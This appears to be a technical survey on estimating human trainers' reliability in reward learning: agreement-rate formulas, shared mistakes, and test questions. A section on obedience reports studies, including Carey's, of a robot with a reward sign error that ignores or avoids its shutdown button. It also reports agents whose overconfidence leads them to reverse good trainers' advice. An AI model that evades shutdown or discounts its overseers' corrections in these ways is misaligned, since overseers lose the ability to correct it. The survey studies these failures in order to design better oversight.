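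Halpern and colleagues criticise the usual practice of treating conflicting answers as noisy observations of one truth, because the conflict may show that people value different things. The answers can partly distinguish noise from different values. Careless trainers disagree with everyone, including each other. Suppose trainers 4 and 5 each agree with the majority on half of the pairs. If both were guessing, they would also agree with each other half of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, they are responding to something that the model leaves out, such as the people in the right column. In a proof of concept, Chhan and colleagues use the eigenvector's weights in a similar way to find minority groups and sort trainers by goal.

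This check works only if trainers 4 and 5 judged some of the same pairs, so it is worth collecting a few shared questions even for a method like TriTrust-PBRL that doesn't need them. High agreement doesn't show whether the two share a goal or a misunderstanding, such as having swapped the buttons. Reversing their answers would correct for swapped buttons but would be badly wrong if they want something else, so somebody should ask them before the system reverses anything.

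## Telling a trainer's error from the agent's own

When a trainer rejects the move an agent prefers, at least one of them is wrong, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. Methods that grade trainers against the agent's experience use the agent's policy as the prior probability that each move is correct. The more confident the agent is, the more these methods attribute the disagreement to trainer error, which works only if the agent's confidence is justified.

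Yamagata and colleagues recommend reviewing the reward function and the lists of states and actions when a low reliability estimate comes from the learning set-up and not from the trainer. But their method returns the same low number whether the trainer or the set-up is the cause. Their experiments always used a correct reward, so they never tested a faulty set-up.

The choice of statistical model for the trainers also affects which answers count as errors. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted Dawid and Skene's model to two collections of safety ratings in which people disagree for legitimate reasons. Because the model allows only one true answer per item, it treated the people who chose the minority answer as incompetent and moved the probability towards "unsafe".

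### The agent as trainer 0

To put the agent and the trainers on an equal footing, we can treat the agent as one more trainer, trainer 0. Its answer to each question is the action it prefers. Its reliability $p_0$ is the probability that this action is the best one, and its skill is $u_0 = 2p_0 - 1$. In a state with two actions, rejecting the agent's choice amounts to recommending the other action, so the rule for agreement rates applies to the agent as it does to everyone else:

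$$c_{01} = 2A_{01} - 1 = u_0 u_1$$

With one trainer, this product is all that the answers determine.

Suppose a designer has entered the reward for a group of two-action states with the wrong sign. The agent prefers the wrong action in every one of them, with confidence 0.9. A trainer with reliability 0.8 approves the agent's choice 20% of the time, so $c_{01} = -0.6$. Many pairs of reliabilities fit this equally well:

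| Agent's accuracy $p_0$ | Trainer's reliability $p_1$ |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.80 |

An agent that treats its confidence as accurate uses $p_0 = 0.9$. The predicted probability of approval is then $0.9C + 0.1(1-C)$, where $C$ is the trainer's reliability. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives $C = 0.125$. The last row gives the true values.

The agent will now reverse good advice. At a reliability of 0.125, the odds that the trainer is right are 1 to 7, so each "wrong" multiplies the odds in favour of the agent's choice by 7. The first one raises its confidence from 0.9 to 0.98. At the true reliability of 0.8, the same feedback would have lowered the confidence to 0.69, and a second "wrong" would have lowered it to 0.36, so the agent would have changed its mind.

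If the trainer judges the same moves many times, the estimate rises from 0.125 to 0.2 but no further. Each state multiplies the odds of "the agent is right and the trainer is usually wrong" against the true explanation by nine, so ten states favour it by about 3.5 billion to one. This figure treats the agent's errors in different states as independent, although a single sign error caused them all. If the agent instead gave a 10% probability to the whole group being reversed, the odds would stay at 9 to 1 however many states it visited, and a moderately strong prior in favour of the trainer could outweigh them.

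### Two more trainers

Now suppose trainers 2 and 3, also with reliability 0.8, judge the same moves and make errors independently. Any two trainers agree 68% of the time, so each of the products $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ is 0.36. The three-trainer formula gives each of them a skill of 0.6. Each approves the agent's choice 20% of the time, so

$$u_0 = \frac{c_{10}}{u_1} = \frac{-0.6}{0.6} = -1$$

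The agent can infer that it is wrong in all of these states. Since there are only two actions, it can take the other action and be right every time, while a majority vote of the three trainers would be right about 90% of the time.

The result depends partly on the reliable-majority assumption, because reversing every sign gives a perfect agent and three trainers with reliability 0.2, which fits the answers just as well. The assumption selects the true solution, where the skills of all four sources add up to 0.8, over the reversed one, where they add up to −0.8. With only two trainers, the formula would still give the size of all three skills, but they would add up to just 0.2, so the choice between the two solutions would be much less secure. An agent that assumed its own skill was positive would pick the wrong solution and conclude that three independent people were all wrong 80% of the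 time.

The agent also has to choose the group of states without using the trainers' answers. If it collected only the states where all three trainers rejected its choice, the trainers would agree every time and the formula would return $u_0 = -1$ even for an excellent agent. It could instead group states by location or by how confident it is.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proposes something like the latter for classifiers. The method can use the answers of three or more annotators with independent errors to estimate how often the true answer is "yes" in each of several intervals of the classifier's scores. For the agent, this would mean collecting the states where its confidence is about 0.9 and estimating how often it is right in them. In the example, the estimate would be zero. The method assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same in every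 interval, which may be false, because states that confuse the agent may also confuse people.

### Mistakes that every trainer shares

The calculation that exposed the agent's error depends on the trainers being independent. Suppose instead that the agent is always right, and that three trainers are each right 90% of the time on 80% of the states but all wrong on the remaining 20%, perhaps because their screen doesn't show the pit there.

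Each trainer's true reliability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Two trainers agree 82% of the time on the ordinary states and always on the others, which makes 85.6% overall, so each product is 0.712. The formula returns a skill of $\sqrt{0.712} \approx 0.84$ and therefore a reliability of 0.92. Each trainer agrees with the agent 72% of the time, so $c_{10} = 0.44$ and

$$u_0 = \frac{0.44}{0.84} \approx 0.52, \qquad p_0 \approx 0.76$$

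The formula overrates the trainers and rates a perfect agent below them. If the agent uses these estimates to combine its own preference with the trainers' answers, any two trainers outvote it. It then chooses the right action 78% of the time, whereas it would be right every time if it ignored the trainers.

In effect, the formula measures how often each trainer's answers match the trainers' shared belief. They match 90% of the time on the ordinary states and always on the rest, for an average of 0.92.

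In this example, the full pattern of answers does contain a clue, because the trainers depart from their shared belief less often when it is wrong than when it is right. If each trainer instead departed from it 10% of the time in every state, the answers would look exactly like those of three independent trainers with reliability 0.9 and an agent with reliability 0.8. The trainers' true reliability would be 0.74 and the agent's would be 1, but no amount of this kind of data could show that.

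*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a general version of this result. It considers sources whose answers depend on the truth only through something they have in common, such as a shared way of representing the problem. The distribution of their answers is the same however closely this common factor tracks the truth. For any rule whose decision depends only on the common factor, the same answers are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. Methods like Dawid and Skene's estimate error rates relative to the common factor, and the answers can't be used to test whether that factor is the truth.

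Some of the clearest measurements of how often real sources share mistakes come from language models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used the agreement of four models from different families to check answers. On 198 problems from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, all four models were wrong together on six. Closer inspection left four genuine cases, or 2%. If each model had independently been wrong on a fifth of the problems, all four would be expected to fail together on about 0.16%. The models made mistakes for shared reasons. On one problem, for example, they all gave an energy per mole where the answer key required it per gram. They never failed together on 530 mathematics problems, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of question.

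People can make the same mistakes because they share biases. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that independence essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention, not from biases related to the content. By that standard, a trainer who sometimes presses the wrong button doesn't violate independence, but several trainers who all dislike moves that pass close to the pit do, even if they've never met.

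*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that accurate trainers are not necessarily independent. It recommends designing for independence, for example by hiding annotators' answers from one another and using models from different families. It also allows errors to be related within a group, as long as errors are independent across at least three groups. For an agent with a dozen trainers, that could mean forming three groups with different instructions and camera views and having the agent treat each group as a single trainer.

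### Checking four sources against each other

Three trainers and the agent form four sources with six pairwise products but only four skills to estimate. If all errors are independent, the products have to satisfy

$$c_{12}\,c_{30} = c_{13}\,c_{20} = c_{10}\,c_{23}$$

because each side equals $u_0u_1u_2u_3$. When all three trainers share the mistake, each side is 0.712 × 0.44 ≈ 0.31, so the answers pass the check and the wrong estimates stand.

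The check does catch a mistake that only some of the trainers share. Suppose trainers 1 and 2 behave as before, but trainer 3 is right 90% of the time in every state. Then $c_{12}$ is still 0.712, but trainer 3 agrees less often with the other two, so $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ are 0.352. With the agent, the products are 0.44 for trainers 1 and 2 and 0.8 for trainer 3. The three sides are now

$$0.712 \times 0.8 \approx 0.57, \qquad 0.352 \times 0.44 \approx 0.15, \qquad 0.44 \times 0.352 \approx 0.15$$

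The side that stands out contains $c_{12}$, but it also contains $c_{30}$. Either trainers 1 and 2 agree too often, or trainer 3 and the agent do. Dropping one suspicious product at a time and solving for the skills from the other five gives two complete explanations:

| | If trainers 1 and 2 share mistakes | If trainer 3 and the agent share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
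| Trainer 3 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agent | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The left column is correct, but the agreement rates fit both columns. Another trainer whose errors are independent of the others' would agree with trainer 3 and the agent. The alternative would then require three sources to share mistakes instead of two, which makes it less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

Ignoring shared mistakes can make the less likely answer look more likely, even when every trainer's reliability is known. Suppose trainers 1 and 2 always give the same answer, with reliability 0.7, and trainer 3 errs independently, with reliability 0.8. When the first two contradict trainer 3, a model that assumes independence gives them a 58% chance of being right, but the true probability is 37%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three language models,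 two of which share training data and prompts, and proposes models with explicit links between annotators.

Researchers have extended the check to larger groups. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) assumes that classifiers fall into groups, each with its own hidden variable, and that members of a group err independently only once that variable is fixed. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies this idea to programs that look for unusual particle collisions. For every set of four classifiers, it computes the difference between two products of covariances, then adds up these differences for each pair. Pairs in the same group get larger totals than pairs in different groups. Using covariances instead of agreement rates also allows for lenient trainers. The agent then has to record whether it would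 choose a particular action, such as left. If it recorded whether it approves its own choice, the answer would always be yes, and a constant answer has no covariance with anything.

The check needs a lot of data when trainers share few mistakes. In the example, if trainers 1 and 2 shared mistakes on only 2% of the states, the sides would be 0.52 and 0.47, and the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 450 shared questions. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) reports that a related test on language models acting as judges needed far more data. It detected a fairly strong leftover correlation among the judges 6% of the time with 500 items, which is no better than its false alarm rate, 16% with 2,000 items, and 99% with 10,000. Human trainers who pass the check after a few hundred questions may therefore still share mistakes.

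### Agents that copy their trainers

An agent that learned from the trainers' answers is not an independent fourth source. Suppose three trainers with reliability 0.8 and independent errors have taught an agent that now follows their majority vote in 80% of two-action states and guesses in the rest. Each trainer agrees with the majority vote on 84% of questions, partly because the trainer's own answer counts in that vote. So $c_{10}$ is 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.54, and dividing by the trainer's skill of 0.6 gives an estimated skill of 0.91 for the agent. That corresponds to an accuracy of 0.95, but the agent's true accuracy is 0.82.

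The four-way check doesn't detect this, because the agent copies all three trainers equally. If the agent had copied the vote perfectly, the formula would have returned a skill of 1.13, an impossible value that would at least have been a warning.

This problem affects every method in which the agent's reward comes only from the trainers, including MTIRL and systems that learn from comparisons. Yamagata and colleagues' agent is better protected because it learns its own policy from the environment's rewards. An agent without such rewards could train a separate copy of itself for each trainer, leaving out that trainer's answers, and compare each trainer with the matching copy. If the agent in the example had learned only from trainer 2, its true skill would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and estimating its skill from its agreement with trainers 1 and 3 would give the same figure. Leaving out a trainer's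 answers doesn't help when the remaining trainers have the same misconception, because the copy learns it from them.

### Advice about something the agent can't see

A trainer can also look unreliable because the agent doesn't perceive what the trainer is reacting to. In the nine-square world, suppose people, whom the agent can't perceive, stand in the right column on 30% of its visits to b1. Every trainer rejects the move right on those visits and approves it on the others. In the agent's records, each trainer has approved the same move in the same state 70% of the time, like someone with a reliability of 0.7, although all of the advice was correct.

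Agreement between trainers can help tell their errors from the agent's, provided that the agent records when each verdict was given. Trainers who judge the same visit always agree, while those who judge different visits agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If their errors were independent, both figures would be 58%. A gap between them means that something changes from visit to visit and affects all the trainers' verdicts. Methods in the Advise family lose this evidence because they add up approvals and disapprovals for each state. If the agent instead treats every visit as a separate question, the formula for trainer 0 correctly gives a reliability of 1 for the trainers and 0.7 for the agent. However, a video feed that freezes for everyone on some visits would produce the same gap, so someone should check the recordings.

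Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee and learns what people want from how they guide it. The robot considers a fixed list of features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. For a path $\mathbf{x}$ with feature values $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$, it assumes that people choose paths with probability

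$$\Pr(\mathbf{x}) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(\mathbf{x})}$$

The weights $\theta$ describe what the person cares about, and $\beta$ is like the trust values in comparison models. The person moves at random when $\beta = 0$ and follows the weights closely when $\beta$ is high. The robot estimates $\beta$ together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If no weights explain a person's behaviour, the estimated $\beta$ is low for every choice of weights, which Bobu and colleagues take as a sign that the list of features is incomplete.

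In their simulations, a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table got the highest confidence, and a real person's shaky version got a moderately high one. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not on the robot's list, got the lowest. Someone who estimated only the trainer's reliability would have concluded that the third demonstrator was moving almost at random.

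Twelve volunteers then demonstrated with the real arm. When they steered around the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the right feature. When they steered around their own bodies, its confidence was low, as intended. The method failed when the volunteers started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was the reason for the detour. An agent can thus misread a trainer without lowering its estimate of the trainer's reliability.

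In a further study, 12 people pushed the moving arm to correct it. The robot estimated $\beta$ from how efficiently each push changed the features it knew about, and learned little from pushes that seemed inefficient. When people corrected the angle of the cup, which the robot didn't represent, this method caused significantly less unwanted learning than a fixed $\beta$, but the robot still didn't learn how they wanted the cup angled. When they corrected a feature the robot knew, the two methods did equally well. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction could stop and ask, or in some applications discard the correction and carry on. Asking seems a much better default, because the correction may be the only evidence that a feature is missing.

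*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that modifies itself to do well on a narrow measure can discard distinctions that seem useless for reward, such as those involving consent or harm. Corrections that depend on those distinctions would then look to the agent like noise or isolated exceptions. The paper supports this with theory and illustrative experiments, not observations of deployed systems.

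### What a person's choices leave open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more basic ambiguity that remains after adding features and trainers. The paper separates a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose somebody takes a shortest route to the goal from every square, going right and then up from b1. This behaviour fits a person who wants to reach the goal and plans well. It also fits a person who wants to avoid the goal but always does the opposite of what would serve that wish, or one who wants nothing and moves out of habit.

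More observations can't decide between these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, and even then, for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. Without further assumptions, an agent can't rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible policy would lose.

The same behaviour can be explained by many combinations of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. The usual way to choose among them is to prefer the simplest. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that this doesn't work if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation in a reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing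 to the length, so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple. An explanation in which the person acts from habit, whatever the reward, is among the simplest of all. The paper also argues, as a conjecture, that a realistic account of human biases must be much longer than these.

The reversed account is the same sign ambiguity, applied to one person's wishes instead of a group's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. One such assumption is that the majority of trainers is reliable. This is reasonable for most groups, but the agent can't confirm it from their answers alone.

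Even when the trainer is perfectly rational and the agent knows it, a correct action may leave the agent unsure of the trainer's goal. Suppose the agent thinks the trainer is equally likely to want it to go to c1 or c3, and sees the trainer move right from a1. Right is the only best move towards c1, but right and up are equally good towards c3. If the trainer chooses between equally good moves at random, the probability of c1 rises only to 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the agent's confidence can be limited in this way whenever every best action for one goal is also among the best for another. A trainer who wanted to be understood would always go up when the goal was c3, and an agent that expected this would be certain of c1 after seeing a move right. How much the agent learns therefore depends partly on its model of the trainer, even if the trainer makes no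 mistakes.

### When the agent should obey

These ambiguities matter most when the trainer is trying to stop the agent. Suppose the agent gives probability $q$ to its planned action being good, and a trainer with reliability $p$ can veto it. A good action gains $g$, a bad one loses $\ell$, and stopping is worth zero. The veto saves $\ell$ when the action is bad and the trainer notices, and it costs $g$ when the action is good and the trainer stops it by mistake. Allowing the veto is therefore better than ignoring it when

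$$\frac{\ell}{g} > \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For the agent with the sign error, $q$ is 0.9. At the fitted reliability of 0.125, the right-hand side is 63, so the agent would allow the veto only if a bad action did more than 63 times as much harm as a good one did good. Even at the trainer's true reliability of 0.8, the ratio would have to exceed 2.25. With equal stakes, the agent allows the veto if $p > q$, so a majority vote of three such trainers, which is right 89.6% of the time, would fall just short. But the agent is always wrong in these states, so a veto would be worth having whatever the stakes. Correcting the estimate of the trainer's reliability is therefore not enough if the agent remains overconfident.

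*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the same two conditions from the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that continuing would be bad. This holds as long as the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and it considers the person's interventions sufficiently rational. An overconfident agent fails the first condition, and an agent that wrongly rates its trainer's reliability as low fails the second.

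*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences and acts on them does better than one that always obeys. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains. But this assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations with ten features, a robot that was missing some of them obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still reached the full benefit in the end. The paper therefore advises giving the robot too many features instead of too few.

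That advice has a drawback. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot with a richer set of hypotheses can more easily explain away each piece of human input as slight noise. It may then need many more corrections to detect that something important is still missing.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying for a fixed number of rounds, ten in their simulations. For each order, it works out the most likely preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. They nearly always should, because almost any action is best under some set of preferences. An exception is the middle one of three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), since no weights make it the single best choice. If a person keeps ordering actions of this kind, they probably care about something the robot doesn't record, so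 the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test removed much of the damage from missing features and did no harm when none were missing.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a test can miss a model's error if the test shares that error. Suppose a person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats both as the same action and always carries out the worse one. By the robot's own records, it predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test and keeps doing the wrong thing indefinitely. Treating the robot as trainer 0 would not help, because the records would show complete agreement between the robot and the person, and both would be rated as always right.

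Carey's main example is a sign error in the reward. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. With probability 0.1, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that makes −50 look like 54, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The −50 therefore occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the average reward by 2.5 points, which is more than the person can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown button doesn't change this, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The robot gives no probability to its own reward function being wrong, so even the clearest order can't make it recognize the error.

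If the robot's programming forces it to shut down on command, the person can earn an average of 0.9 points. But in a variant where the robot can avoid the place where the button works, the faulty robot does so. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong, and a reward that makes it indifferent stops working as soon as avoiding the button brings any benefit. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove it. He considers this feasible but doesn't provide a design.

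Obeying the trainer can also be a mistake, since the agent sometimes knows more. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has inspected its workspace and knows of dangers its supervisor can't see. In the model, the agent chooses whether to ask and the person chooses whether to oversee. This arrangement is sensible for ordinary decisions, where a wrong veto and a wrong action do about the same harm.

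Orders to stop differ from other advice because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm and people can undo it. An agent can use reliability estimates to weigh advice about which move is best, but it should ignore them when a trainer orders it to stop. Otherwise, an agent that had estimated a good trainer's reliability at 0.125 would treat "stop" as a reason to continue.

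## Using known answers and testing the estimates

For advice other than an order to stop, the agent still has to weigh its trainers against each other, and it can't detect a reversed solution or a mistake they all share from their answers alone. It can detect both by asking the trainers questions whose answers it also gets from another source, if there are enough of these questions and they resemble the ones it normally asks.

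### What a test question is worth

A *test question* is one whose correct answer somebody already knows. The trainers see it among the ordinary questions and shouldn't be able to tell the difference. The designer of the nine-square world, for example, could work out by hand that right is the best move from b1 and then ask each trainer about it. If a trainer with reliability $p$ answers $n$ test questions, the share of right answers estimates $p$ with a standard error of

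$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a trainer is right 80% of the time, the standard error of their estimated accuracy is 0.08 after 25 questions with known answers and 0.04 after 100. Reaching 0.04 for five trainers takes 500 answers, a tenth of the total if each trainer answers 1,000 questions.

Very short tests can get even the direction wrong. With five questions, a trainer at 0.8 gets two or fewer right with probability

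$$0.2^5 + 5(0.8)(0.2)^4 + 10(0.8)^2(0.2)^3 \approx 0.06$$

A trainer who is right 80% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting most of five test questions wrong. An agent that believed this result would reverse the trainer's good advice. For a trainer who is right 60% of the time, the chance is 32% with five questions and still 15% with 25.

Agreement rates greatly reduce the number of test questions the agent needs to find the sign. Once it knows the sizes of the skills and which trainers side with each other, only one sign is missing for the whole group, so it can pool everybody's test answers. Suppose trainers with reliabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 all answer the same three test questions. The agent adds each trainer's log-odds weight for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. It keeps the current solution if the total is positive and reverses it otherwise, which gives the wrong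 sign only about 1.5% of the time. A handful of test questions can therefore replace the reliable-majority assumption, and the agent needs a hundred per trainer only to measure the level. In EM, it can include test questions by setting the probability of the known answer to 1 and never updating it.

Known answers can show whether shared mistakes have inflated the reliability estimates. The three trainers who couldn't see the pit had a true reliability of 0.72, but the agreement formula gave 0.92. On 100 test questions drawn from all the states, each would score about 72, with a standard error of 4.5, so the gap would be obvious. If they shared mistakes on only 2% of the states, their true reliability would be 0.88 and the formula would give 0.90, and telling the two apart would take about 1,000 test questions per trainer. Counting the questions that all three get wrong takes fewer questions.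 In 300 test questions, independent trainers would all be wrong about 0.3 times on average, while trainers who shared mistakes on 2% of the states would all be wrong about six times.

This only works if the test covers the states where the mistake occurs and if whoever wrote the answers doesn't share it.

### Where the known answers come from

| Source | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved in advance | somebody has to solve them | they tend to be the easy ones |
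| Outcomes the agent saw later | many attempts | noise, and errors in the reward |
| A small panel of specialists | expensive time | specialists make mistakes too |

Checking trainers' advice against outcomes takes none of their time. If a trainer approves moving up from b1 and the agent falls into the pit, one attempt is enough to show that the advice was wrong. Smaller differences take more attempts to detect. Moving right from b1 is worth only one point more than bumping into the wall, and an agent that is still learning wanders afterwards, which makes its totals vary. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the agent has to try each move about 72 times before the one-point gap is twice its standard error. Outcomes also can't reveal a faulty reward, because the agent uses that same reward to score them.

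Specialists can judge questions that nobody can solve, but scoring trainers against them needs a correction. A trainer at 0.8 agrees with a specialist at 0.9 on 74% of two-way questions, so the raw score is too low. If $A$ is the agreement rate and $q$ the specialist's reliability, then

$$p = \frac{A - (1-q)}{2q-1} = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.80$$

provided that their errors are independent. The division also magnifies the noise. Reaching a standard error of 0.04 now takes about 190 questions instead of 100. With a majority of three such specialists, who are right together 97% of the time, about 120 questions would do, but each of them costs three specialist answers.

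Questions of taste require checking many more answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study people who compare pairs of language-model responses, and assume that each person answers a share $\eta$ of the questions carefully and guesses at the rest. They calculated how many answers an expert has to check to tell a fully careful person from one who is careful only 80% or 90% of the time. On three of four real datasets, it took 100 to 500 answers per person, even for an ideal expert who knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, far fewer were enough. A person who produces 1,000 answers a week would need a few hundred checked, and Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the work.

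Their alternative is to ask the same person some questions twice. A careful person nearly always gives the same answer again, and a guesser does so half the time. If careful people guess on a small fraction $\delta$ of the questions when they meet them again, the two answers match with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Suppose someone is careful 90% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.02, and the responses are so close that only three quarters of people would prefer the same one. The standard error of the estimated $\eta$ is then about 0.05 after 100 repeated questions, and about 0.39 after 100 comparisons with an expert whose own preferences vary in the same way.

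Repeated questions detect only carelessness, though. A trainer with a settled misconception gives the same wrong answer both times, which is the problem with MTIRL's re-asking rule. A trainer who always picks the response on the left also gets a perfect consistency score. Swapping the two sides on the second showing would catch that habit, but not the habit of always picking the longer response.

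### When test questions mislead

Questions that are easy to solve in advance are usually easy for the trainers too. The trainer with ability 1.5 in the GLAD example was right 95% of the time on easy questions but only 57% on hard ones. An agent that tested this trainer only on easy questions would give every later answer a weight of 3.0, when answers to hard questions should get 0.3. Choosing ordinary questions by entropy makes the error worse, because the agent then asks mostly about moves it finds hard to judge. The remedy is to pick the test questions at random from those the agent has already asked and have specialists answer them afterwards.

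Trainers may recognise test questions because the same ones keep coming back or because they look unusually tidy. A trainer who is careful only on those could score 0.95 on the test and guess at everything else. Comparing trainers' answers to ordinary questions can reveal this. On questions with two possible answers, a trainer whose reliability really is 0.95 agrees with a colleague of reliability 0.8 on 77%, while a guesser agrees on 50%, and 100 shared questions are plenty to tell the two apart. If a trainer's test score is much higher than their agreement with others implies, the test probably no longer measures their ordinary work. It helps to retire old test questions and to mix test questions in at irregular intervals.

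### Whom to ask next

When trainers judge actions as right or wrong and charge different prices, the agent can compare the price of each answer with how much it adds to $S$, the sum that determines how fast a group's error rate falls. A trainer with reliability 0.9 adds as much as 25 trainers with reliability 0.6, so the more reliable trainer is worth up to 25 times the price.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes a case study with realistic prices. The "trainers" are three ways of testing a patient for COVID-19. Each has a *rationality*, which is the same as the trust value in comparison models except that it can't be negative. The rationalities are 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. When comparing two patients whose utilities differ by 1, the tests would be right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time.

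| Test | Price (US dollars) | Right | Adds to $S$ | Adds per 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 1.20 | 59% | 0.016 | 1.34 |
| Antigen test | 42 | 79% | 0.204 | 0.48 |
| PCR test | 62 | 93% | 0.653 | 1.05 |

The antigen test is the worst buy. The PCR test is a better choice in practice than the survey. On paper, 41 surveys add as much information as one PCR test and cost less, at 49 dollars, but 41 surveys of the same patient would repeat the same mistakes. Asking one cheap trainer the same question many times has the same problem.

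Asking a trainer is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that moving right is better than moving down in b1, the better move earns one more point, and the agent expects to pass through b1 fifty more times. After one answer from a trainer who is right 80% of the time, the agent will pick the better move 80% of the time instead of 60%, which is worth 10 points over the fifty visits. One answer from a trainer who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even if the trainer disagrees, the agent will only be left evenly split between the two moves. Answers from two such trainers are worth about 2.4 points, because the agent will change its choice if both disagree with it. An agent that considers only the next answer would never ask the first of these two trainers.

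Freedman and colleagues therefore have their agent plan several steps ahead. At each step it either acts or gives up some reward to get a comparison from a trainer of its choice, and it decides by simulating the possible answers and what it would do after each. In simulations, the agent that chose its trainers learned the utilities more accurately than one given a random trainer each time, which usually failed to find the best option. It also earned more than agents that collected advice for a fixed period and then stopped. The test against those agents was unfair, because they relied on a trainer with rationality 0.01, who is right only about 52% of the time even on the clearest comparison in the worked example.

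In the vaccine study, the planning agent found the best vaccine without many expensive tests. An agent that never tested earned slightly more during the trial but didn't learn which vaccine was best. But the simulated tests were much more accurate than real ones. At the study's largest utility difference, 7.5, the survey is right 94% of the time.

For comparisons, the most accurate trainer isn't always the most informative. Suppose the agent already knows that one route is better than another, but not whether by 1 point or by 3. A trainer with trust 5 picks the better route more than 99% of the time in either case, so the answer gives the agent almost no information about the gap. A trainer with trust 1 picks it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. A wrong choice from this trainer is therefore nearly six times as likely if the gap is 1.

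In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) present a method that, for each pair of options, asks the trainer whose answer should most reduce the expected error in the learned reward. They tested it with 21 simulated trainers, whose trust ranged from 0 to 4, over 100 questions about restaurants. It learned the reward faster than methods that always asked the most accurate trainer or chose one at random. It asked accurate trainers first, to learn which restaurants were better, and noisier ones later, to learn by how much.

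The rule requires trust values on an absolute scale, which can't be determined from comparisons alone. Barnett and colleagues assume the agent has these values, but one test pair with a known difference is enough to fix the scale. A trainer who picks the 7-point route over the 5-point route 80% of the time has a trust of $\ln(0.8/0.2)/2 \approx 0.69$. Freedman and colleagues use the same formula. They note that if the difference is unknown, having every trainer judge the same pair still puts their trust values on a common scale.

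If the agent mostly asks the trainers it rates highest, a good trainer with an unlucky start gets few further questions, so the low estimate has little chance to recover. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates may vary with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the agent would stop hearing from whole groups. Spreading a small share of the questions across all trainers would help with both problems.

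### Paying for careful answers

Liu and colleagues also ask how pay could make trainers more careful. A company can't see how much care a trainer takes, but it can base pay on how many repeated questions get matching answers. They compare a bonus for reaching a set number of matches with *linear* pay, which rises steadily with the share of matches. They judge both against what the company would gain if it could see each trainer's care directly.

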